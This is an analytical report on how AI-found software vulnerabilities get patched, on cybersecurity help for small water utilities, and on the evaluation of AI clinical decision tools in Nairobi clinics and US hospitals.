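Code owners can also make quick progress with a weaker model. Businesses using Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Opus 4.7, which any customer could buy. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them (dashboard figures quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Anthropic says this is because the businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who have to coordinate before publishing.

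The comparison is rough, because the businesses may have fixed easier or less important flaws. Still, it suggests that it matters a great deal whether the person who finds a flaw has the authority and staff to fix it, perhaps more than whether they have the best model. That favours tools that developers can run on their own code, even when the model stays on a central server.

### The same fixes as a share of different totals

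For open-source software, Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Until Anthropic sends the maintainer a report, an entry shows only a date and a hash, a code computed from the description of the flaw. Afterwards it also shows the finding's status and severity ratings. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can use the hash to check that the description hasn't changed since the entry was made.

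On 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, or 5,276 after excluding 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck, counted these 5,276 as real, unique vulnerabilities. Nobody has independently confirmed that all of them are real, since more than half of the reports went to maintainers unchecked. The ledger marked 217 as fixed.

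The dashboard, as already mentioned, counts 629 patches on the same date. The choice between these counts and the choice of total change the result enormously:

| Share of | 217 fixed (ledger) | 629 patched (dashboard) |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 candidates | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 5,276 ledger entries, without duplicates and withdrawals | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

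The first row compares fixes with all the candidate flaws the models found. The share is low mainly because most candidates were still waiting for someone to validate them, so maintainers didn't know about them. It would fall further if Anthropic ran more scans, even if maintainers worked faster. The other two rows better reflect how many flaws get fixed once they reach someone who can act on them. Even those shares somewhat understate maintainers' performance, because many reports were recent and maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it is published.

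Infosecurity Magazine gives 217 as less than 0.5% of the total, but it is a little under 0.6% of 37,966. More importantly, the article says that 4,866 entries had gone to maintainers and gives this as almost 13% of the 5,276 relevant entries. It is 92% of the relevant entries and about 13% of all the candidates. Most of the flaws left in the ledger had therefore reached a maintainer, and the delay was in fixing them.

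The ledger has lagged behind the dashboard from the beginning. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports that the ledger showed 27 fixed findings in June, when the dashboard already listed 97 patches. In September the ledger showed 202 and the dashboard 421. The ledger may lag because Anthropic waits to reveal a flaw until users have had time to install the fix, but Garrity suspects that nobody reviews the ledger carefully enough. The gap makes Anthropic's higher figure harder to verify.

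### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity's November analysis for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is the most detailed outside criticism. He finds that the ledger gained just 15 fixes after September while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. The second number is right, and it supports his complaint that flaws are being found far faster than they are fixed. But the dashboard gained 208 patches over the same period, so his claim that fixes have stalled depends on the slower of the two records. On the dashboard, the share of reported flaws with a patch roughly doubled, from 6% in May to 12% in November.

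He also asks how the "true positive rate", the share of reviewed findings that the security firms confirmed, can be as high as 94.2% with so many duplicates and withdrawals. Part of the answer is that Anthropic counts duplicates of real flaws as true positives. It also counts bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the threats the program is meant to resist. Some withdrawals are clerical, since editing an entry's details gives it a new hash.

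So even an accurate rate may not help a maintainer much in judging whether a report is worth reading. The rate also covers only the findings the firms reviewed, and they prioritised those that looked serious. The other 31,590 candidates could be of much lower quality.

The severity ratings are a more damaging problem. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. Anthropic's original headline was about thousands of high-severity flaws, and 6,202 of its open-source findings had that label in May, on the model's own estimate. The security firms had assessed 1,752 of these by then and agreed with the severity rating for 62.4%. If maintainers are right more often than the model, a queue sorted by Claude's ratings will put many minor bugs ahead of dangerous ones.

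Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding work for people who were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The first reason has since weakened. In October, the company said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

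Anthropic responded by asking maintainers to do more of the validation. The Open Source Security Scanner (OSS Scanner) lets them request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which automatically tests open-source programs, inspired the design. Anthropic also said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. By November it counted only 3,225 direct reports, after excluding many that repeated its own findings, though maintainers had presumably read at least some of these.

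### What happened at curl

The data-transfer program curl, which billions of devices rely on, is a good case for judging the value of such reports. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying for bug reports because people were flooding the project with poor AI-generated ones. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called the launch of Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The scan of curl had reported five vulnerabilities, of which one was confirmed, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

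Yet curl chose to join OSS Scanner in late October. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's analysis rated all but one as low severity. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and 3 not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

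The scanner therefore correctly identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but a vulnerability in only 11% of cases. Both are fair measures of accuracy, which helps explain why Anthropic and its critics disagree so much about the same kind of work. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but far too often label problems as vulnerabilities.

Results from one program can't show how good the scanner is in general, and flaws are unusually hard to find in curl. Stenberg (2026) noted that the earlier Mythos report had described curl as one of the most heavily tested and audited programs written in C. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. A neglected program would probably have more serious flaws to find, though it might have nobody to fix them.

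Whether a bug endangers anyone depends on how people use the program, which maintainers know better than a model or a hired firm. It is sensible to let them judge, but this also leaves them with the work. Stenberg complains that the reports are much too long, and most of the suggested patches needed a person to analyse the problem and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. He says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

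Other projects also have trouble with the volume of reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the OpenSSL team, which maintains widely used encryption software, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

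One remedy is to report minor flaws in public. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to do this for flaws of low and medium severity, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Anyone can then help to assess or fix them. Attackers can read the reports too, so this suits flaws that few attackers would bother to exploit.

Another remedy is to pay for repairs. IBM and Red Hat describe their Project Lightwell as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and supply tested patches. The security company Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and hopes to maintain programs that nobody else looks after. The US government launched its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July. These efforts centralise repair as well as discovery, which could work well for abandoned software. For an active project like curl, the same few maintainers would still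 have to approve an outside engineer's fix.

### How many attacks this prevented

Nobody knows how many attacks Glasswing has stopped. Anthropic gives one direct example, in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and block a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that did not involve finding flaws in code.

VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue of software flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings matter less than the launch suggested. He may be right, but a flaw fixed before any attacker finds it also goes unexploited, so the low number doesn't show whether the programme prevented hundreds of attacks or none.

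It would help to know how often other people find the same flaws. There is a little evidence that they do. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, and Stenberg thinks someone else would have found curl's 45 if the project hadn't asked for them. Repairing these flaws is worth more if attackers with similar tools would have found them too, but Glasswing deserves less of the credit if other defenders would have found them anyway. Because the ledger has dated hashes, researchers could eventually measure how often outsiders rediscover a flaw between the dates of its hash and the report.

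The effect of a different access policy is even harder to estimate. Wider access in April would have let more owners search and fix their own code, which seems to be the fastest way to get a patch. It would also have given attackers a tool that no company knew how to safeguard, when almost none of the flaws had fixes. Narrower access might have spared maintainers some of the reports, but 150 organisations, including water and power suppliers, would have waited longer for access.

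Anthropic admitted members in two waves, in April and in June, so a researcher could make only a weak comparison of attacks on each group's products during the two months in between. The company chose the first members because their software was so important, which also makes it a more attractive target, and many of the fixes took longer than two months to reach users.

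## Protecting water utilities, schools and other small organisations

Glasswing's partners released thousands of patches, but a patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. Large companies employ people to install them. The town of Cavendish, Vermont, has two water and wastewater operators. One of them said it was scary to be the only door between Iranian hackers and the town's water, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

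He said this in September 2025. One Monday morning the following July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water and drew on a backup tank. Workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump.

The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said hackers targeted more than 100 American water and wastewater systems in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). Officials suspected Iran. The hackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. They changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to disconnect the controllers. Some utilities lost pressure and others flooded, according to the FBI's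 *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

CISA (2026) urged owners to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible. This requires no patch or AI model, but someone at the utility has to know that the controller is exposed.

### Why fixes don't reach small utilities

The United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) gives a lower count of nearly 144,000 drinking water systems. About 49,500 of these are community systems, which serve the same residents all year. 81% of community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer,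 and these small systems together supply only 7% of customers.

Small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors, according to a former White House cyber official (MeriTalk, 2026). Even a utility with more staff may be unable to install a fix. The controllers that open valves and dose chemicals can't be updated on demand, partly because the manufacturer has to certify each update, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told NPR. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) describes operators whose 30-year-old controllers will never get an official fix because the manufacturers no longer exist.

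Contractors can leave behind equipment that the utility doesn't know about. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, CISA warned that some exposed connections were cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and might not have documented. A contractor may also give every customer much the same set-up. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) reports that the FBI saw this at several of the victims. An attacker who has beaten one such set-up has a better chance against the others.

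Large utilities have security failings too. In 2024 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people, without trying to break into them. The resulting *Management Implication Report* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2024) covers weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. According to the Congressional Research Service, 97 of the systems had critical or high-risk weaknesses. Those 97 serve about 26.6 million people, more than the roughly 23 million served by all the country's small community systems combined.

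The EPA also said in 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements to assess their risks and plan for emergencies, though its inspectors may not have chosen a representative sample. The requirements don't apply to systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, and the EPA has little power to extend them. In 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but withdrew the instruction within months, after a legal challenge.

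### What local help does at one utility

Suppose a technician spends a week at a utility the size of Braham's. She starts by walking round the site with an operator and listing every controller, computer and connection. Federal advice published by the FBI is to begin with devices that are on the internet or can't be operated by hand. The walk takes longer than an automatic network scan, but Ellis warns that a scan that is harmless in an office can permanently disable an old controller. An AI model could help her identify a part or search a manual, but she would have to find a modem in a locked cabinet herself.

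She then removes the connections nobody needs, puts the others behind a secure gateway and replaces the default passwords. CISA recommends these steps, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*, and none of them requires AI. However, an operator who used to check the tanks from home may have to drive in at night. Some operators accept this. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told NPR that he had kept such technology out of his system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

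Disconnecting equipment from the internet also helps against attackers who use AI, because scripts that search the internet for targets can't find it. US agencies have warned that attackers use AI-assisted scripts to find vulnerable Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*.

The technician also saves a copy of each controller's program, so that staff can restore it after an attack, and arranges for a security firm to monitor the network. AI probably helps most with monitoring, since software can sort through thousands of routine events and pass the few unusual ones to a person. The utility still needs someone on staff who can answer the firm's call and knows which pump to stop.

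AI agents that defend a water plant by themselves are still a research project. Vanderbilt University researchers plan to build simulated copies of a few utilities' systems and have attacking and defending agents compete inside them, according to the University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative's *Hunting Viruses in Your Water System* (2026).

Before she leaves, the staff turn off the automatic controls and run the plant by hand. Ellis suggests a "day without the Internet" as a drill. According to the FBI, the harm from the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. In 2023, hackers took over a controller in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, whose default password was "1111", according to CSO's *Water system attacks spark calls for cybersecurity regulation*. The utility switched to manual operation and its water was never at risk. A model could draft the checklist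 for a drill like this, but the staff would have to run the drill to find out whether the old hand valve still turns.

### Volunteers, monitoring and regional centres

DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, recruited nearly 450 volunteer experts over two years and paired many of them with utilities in seven states. The University of Chicago Cyber Policy Initiative, which runs the project, says the volunteers strengthened individual utilities but also exposed "the intractable problem of scaling security" across 150,000 utilities.

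In August 2026 the project and the National Rural Water Association therefore opened the Water Watch Center. It pays security firms, initially five, to monitor and advise utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. About 45,000 community systems are small enough to qualify.

By late November the centre was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*), and more than 100 systems had contacted it (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). This is a respectable start for a programme less than four months old, but 100 systems are only about 0.2% of those that qualify, or roughly four in each of the 26 states. A utility that has contacted the centre may still have its controller on the internet.

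*Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026) reports that the centre depends on donations and that its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in. But the government may be reducing its role. Hinchman notes that the 2027 budget request would cut CISA's work with infrastructure owners by about 65%.

On 31 August, Texas and the White House launched Project Watershed 250, which offers utilities free assessments, help with repairs and defensive tools. MeriTalk described the offer in late October but gave no results. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, 2026) calls the project well intentioned but argues that it doesn't address the underlying causes, including utilities' lack of money and staff and the EPA's limited authority.

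Other programmes serve schools, libraries and local governments. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) describes regional security centres in Arizona, Texas and Oregon that give public bodies free, ongoing help, and university clinics that provide volunteers. Texas bases its regional centres at universities, so students gain experience while they help. Indiana's CyberTrack programme has reached school districts, libraries and local governments in most of the state's counties. As with the water programmes, this figure measures how many places got help, not how many attacks failed.

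Local help also can't fix everything a school depends on. In May 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Canvas, a teaching platform, to steal data and disrupt classes for 30 million users at over 8,000 schools and universities. A technician visiting one of those schools probably couldn't have repaired Canvas, but she could have helped teachers prepare to work without it for a week.

### The coaching study

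Cleaveland supports her case for hands-on help with a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a cybersecurity programme. The Cyber Readiness Institute, which offers free security training, ran the study from 2023 to 2025 with Microsoft, which sponsored it, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. One employee at each utility took an online course on passwords, software updates, fraudulent emails and file storage, and wrote a plan for responding to an attack. Most of these employees met regularly with a coach.

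Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that of 113 utilities that expressed interest in the course, 72 began it and 43 finished. Twelve of the 72 chose to work without a coach. Because the utilities chose whether to have a coach, the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much their staff already knew.

Microsoft states that 76.7% of coached utilities finished, compared with 23.3% of the others, and Cybersecurity Dive repeated the figures. But 76.7% of the 60 coached utilities would be 46, and only 43 utilities finished in total. The percentages are probably the shares of finishers that did and didn't have a coach, since they match 33 and 10 out of 43.

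| Meaning of the percentages | Coached utilities that finished (of 60) | Uncoached utilities that finished (of 12) | Total (Microsoft reports 43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rates | 46 (76.7%) | about 3 (23.3%) | about 49 |
| Shares of all finishers | 33 (55%) | 10 (83%) | 43 |

On the second reading, the utilities without a coach did better, so the study wouldn't support the claim that coaching triples the chance of finishing. It also wouldn't show that coaches are harmful, because only twelve utilities had no coach and the most confident ones may have declined help.

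Other evidence suggests coaching does help. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report* gives completion rates of 72% in another trial with coaches, and 11% and 41% in two trials without them. These trials may have attracted different kinds of organisation, so the comparison is rough. One participant in the water study said she had finished only because she felt accountable to her coach.

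Finishing the course is also far from enough to make a utility safe. A utility had to complete the lessons, submit written policies and confirm that it had trained its staff, but nobody had to check whether its pump controller was connected to the internet. Some participants asked for more material on industrial equipment. More than 90% of the 57 people who answered a survey said they understood the basics better, and about as many said they were likely to act on the training, but the survey didn't measure whether they did.

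The study tells us more about how hard it is to get utilities to accept free help. The organisers phoned more than 1,100 utilities, but only a handful began the course. Industry associations had more success recruiting, and over half of the utilities they recruited finished, compared with a third of the others. The course was supposed to take an hour a week for six weeks, but most utilities needed much longer because they were short of staff. Several stopped 84% of the way through, apparently thinking they had finished because the final module opened with a lesson titled "Congratulations".

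### How the PHP fix reached large and small websites

Small organisations are sometimes better off when they don't have to install security fixes themselves. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released an urgent fix for two critical flaws. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), researchers had found them in August with the help of an AI model, though a person decided where to look. The flaws could let an attacker crash a site, read its memory or, in some cases, take control of the server.

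PHP's developers had planned a coordinated release, but the details leaked two days early and one company released its patch before the others. Attackers were scanning for vulnerable sites within hours of the official announcement on 21 October. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who couldn't install the fix to take their site offline.

London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Organisations like these have people who can make that decision quickly and then repair the servers. Many small website owners rent space on a hosting company's shared server, so they had to wait for the company to act. Once it did, they would have had the fix even if they had never heard of the problem. A small business running an old version of PHP on its own server was probably worst off, because old versions got no official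 fix, although some suppliers adapted the fix for them.

About three weeks later, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly involving firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. To take control, an attacker needs to know how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, which is difficult to learn remotely without crashing the program. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 also said that many of the attack programs in circulation had been generated with AI by people who didn't know how to make them work.

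So small websites seem to have escaped mainly because the attack was difficult, rather than because their owners were prepared. Some may not have escaped, since an attacker could have stolen passwords from memory without taking over the server, and earlier break-ins may still come to light.

### The cost of reaching everyone

In 2025 the EPA worked directly with 277 water systems and removed 350 vulnerabilities, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026). The number of vulnerabilities removed is better evidence of protection than the number of utilities that signed up. But at that rate the agency would need about 180 years to reach every community system once, and almost none would be ready within a buffer of four to seven months.

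More money would help a lot. Kramer and colleagues describe a Senate bill that would dedicate $600 million a year to water cybersecurity, or about $12,000 per community system. At an illustrative cost of $120,000 a year each, that would pay for 5,000 travelling technicians. Each could look after ten utilities, spending about five weeks a year at each. But this would leave nothing for new equipment, wastewater plants or schools, and it might be hard to find 5,000 people who understand both computer security and pumps.

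It might also be better to start with large water systems. Small community systems serve fewer than 600 people on average, while those serving 10,000 or more average at least 55,000, so securing one large system can protect about 100 times as many people. But large utilities can more easily hire their own experts, and a hospital may depend on a small utility.

Supporters of local help have several ways to make it cheaper. The American Water Works Association's *AWWA urges expanded U.S. cybersecurity support, measures* (2026) asks Congress to add cybersecurity to the work of "circuit riders", technicians who already travel between rural utilities at federal expense. Utilities can also share a monitoring service, as they do through the Water Watch Center, so that one analyst watches many networks. But they then depend on that analyst's judgement, and the monitoring firm learns where each utility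 is weak. The Congressional Research Service warns that a central collection of utilities' security assessments could become a target.

Safer defaults from suppliers would remove some of the work. After the Aliquippa attack, owners of the same brand of controller were publicly warned to take it off the internet. Researchers could still reach 1,619 of them online in early December 2023, down from about 1,800 eight days earlier. If the manufacturer had given each device its own password, nobody would have had to change the default, "1111". According to Help Net Security's *CISA urges water facilities to secure their Unitronics PLCs* (2023), the official catalogue of software flaws now includes that default password as a vulnerability, which puts some of the responsibility on the manufacturer. But better defaults on new controllers won't help a utility that keeps its old ones for another 20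 years.

Automatic updates would also save work, but they suit a school's laptops better than a water plant's controllers, since a faulty update could stop a pump. At the plant, a sensible compromise is for the supplier to prepare the update and the operator to choose when to install it, with someone standing by to run the pump manually.

Each of these savings gives more control to a monitoring firm, a manufacturer or whoever sends the updates. This matters especially for water because most American water systems are not physically connected, so a failure in one normally stays in one community. If hundreds of systems share a remote service, an intruder or a bad update could reach them all.

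## Clinics and disaster warnings: central models fitted to local conditions

Clinics and flood-prone villages often need information, such as a likely diagnosis or the day the river will rise, whereas small water utilities mostly need people to do practical work on site. A central model can supply this information to thousands of places at once, so local organisations usually adapt one instead of building their own.

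A central model can fail locally because its training data don't match local conditions. For example, a model trained mostly on text from rich countries may recommend a test that a Nairobi clinic can't run. A model can also fail when its output is right but nobody acts on it, perhaps because the alert appears after the patient has gone home. Better local data can correct the first kind of failure but not the second.

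Evaluations need to measure accuracy, use, and lives or income protected separately. Suppose a model forecasts 90% of floods, the warning reaches 60% of households in time, and half of those households act on it in a useful way. The system then helps 27% of households in an average flood (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). Forecasting every flood would raise this to 30%, while getting the original model's warnings to 90% of households in time would raise it to about 40%.

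### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice. A red pop-up stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

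WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box prompting the clinical officer to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home.

Penda adapted the model to local conditions through the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each set of notes, rather than by retraining it (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The prompt covers Kenyan guidelines, common local diseases and Penda's own rules, with examples of what warrants each colour. After staff complained, Penda stopped the tool from asking for tests its clinics don't have. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories. These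 alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the standard. Penda was able to write down fairly easily much of the local knowledge that, according to Hayek, a centre can't have.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors then rated 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

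From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study's other figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. They also saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better records of the same care. Better records probably don't explain all of it, because the raters also found fewer wrong medicines. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis.

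### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

An earlier version of AI Consult worked only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The 2025 version ran automatically, but at first clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda compared the two groups by running the model silently for the second group and recording what it would have shown them.

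Managers visited every clinic and found that the system had slowed down as more clinicians used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so the advice came too late to matter. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

Penda then chose respected clinicians to help their colleagues and told everyone how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with other people's. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Faster software, better prompts, practice and coaching all came at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated. But the underlying model was GPT-4o throughout.

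The coaching didn't work for everyone. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate of unresolved alerts rose towards the end. The median visit also lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, which is a serious drawback in a clinic with a queue.

Before it used a language model, Penda added simple decision trees to its records system in 2019 and 2020 to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality work was going on at the same time. Penda wanted something broader because the decision trees covered few conditions. Still, a clinic with no such system might do better to start with decision trees than with AI Consult.

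### What happened to the patients

The 2025 study found no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards, but it reached fewer than 40% of them by phone. A separate randomised trial at all 16 clinics followed patients much more completely. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) counted treatment failures within 14 days, including unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

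| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient outcome | Not feeling better about a week later | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| With AI Consult | 3.8% | 2.2% (102 of 4,693) |
| Without AI Consult | 4.3% | 2.0% (94 of 4,654) |
| Statistically significant difference? | No | No |
| Main funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failures were slightly more common with the tool in the trial's raw counts. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. If patients at clinics like that were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, the raw counts would make the tool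 look worse than it was. WEMU reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to mistake for a fall in the raw count.

The trial was too small to show whether failures fell. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would have been a very large improvement. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the health charity that sponsored the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but anything from 13 fewer to 1 more is plausible. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would mean about 2,000 fewer failures, with a plausible range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more.

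The documented quality of care did improve. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool. Yet the trial found no difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents. The 4 cents excludes the software, training and clinicians' time, so the tool may not have saved money overall.

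Limited use of the advice was again a problem. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the tool because they wanted to see its effect in ordinary practice.

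Clinicians might have had better results if they had followed more of the tool's good advice, though the trial can't show this. Penda was also unusually well run, with regular audits and feedback. A weaker clinic would have more errors to prevent but might have nobody to fix the prompts or coach the staff.

### Two sepsis alarms

American hospitals had an earlier and harder lesson in fitting a central model to local conditions. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients who get antibiotics quickly are more likely to survive. Epic, which sells electronic medical records software, added a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

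Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic's fact sheet claimed 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert setting they examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

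Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to count as sepsis. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) also reports that the success rate fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis and so had little need for an alert.

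The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, multiple illnesses or cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good warning would presumably save the most lives at these hospitals.

TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, had a much better result. Its developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals and kept adjusting it with the staff. Clinicians wanted fewer vague warnings, for example, so at one hospital the system waited for a sign of organ trouble before alerting them. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts. At one large health system using Epic's model, staff acknowledged 13% of alerts in 2023.

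The main study followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before they got antibiotics, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did. For patients the system also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, Medical Xpress (2022) reports. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.

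This is still weaker evidence than a trial would give. The study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts didn't, all in hospitals with TREWS. A doctor may respond faster on a quiet ward or when a case is easier to recognise, and either could affect survival. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, but they probably couldn't measure how busy each nurse was. There is randomised evidence on an earlier step, how quickly patients get treatment. In a trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with a machine-learning alert got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

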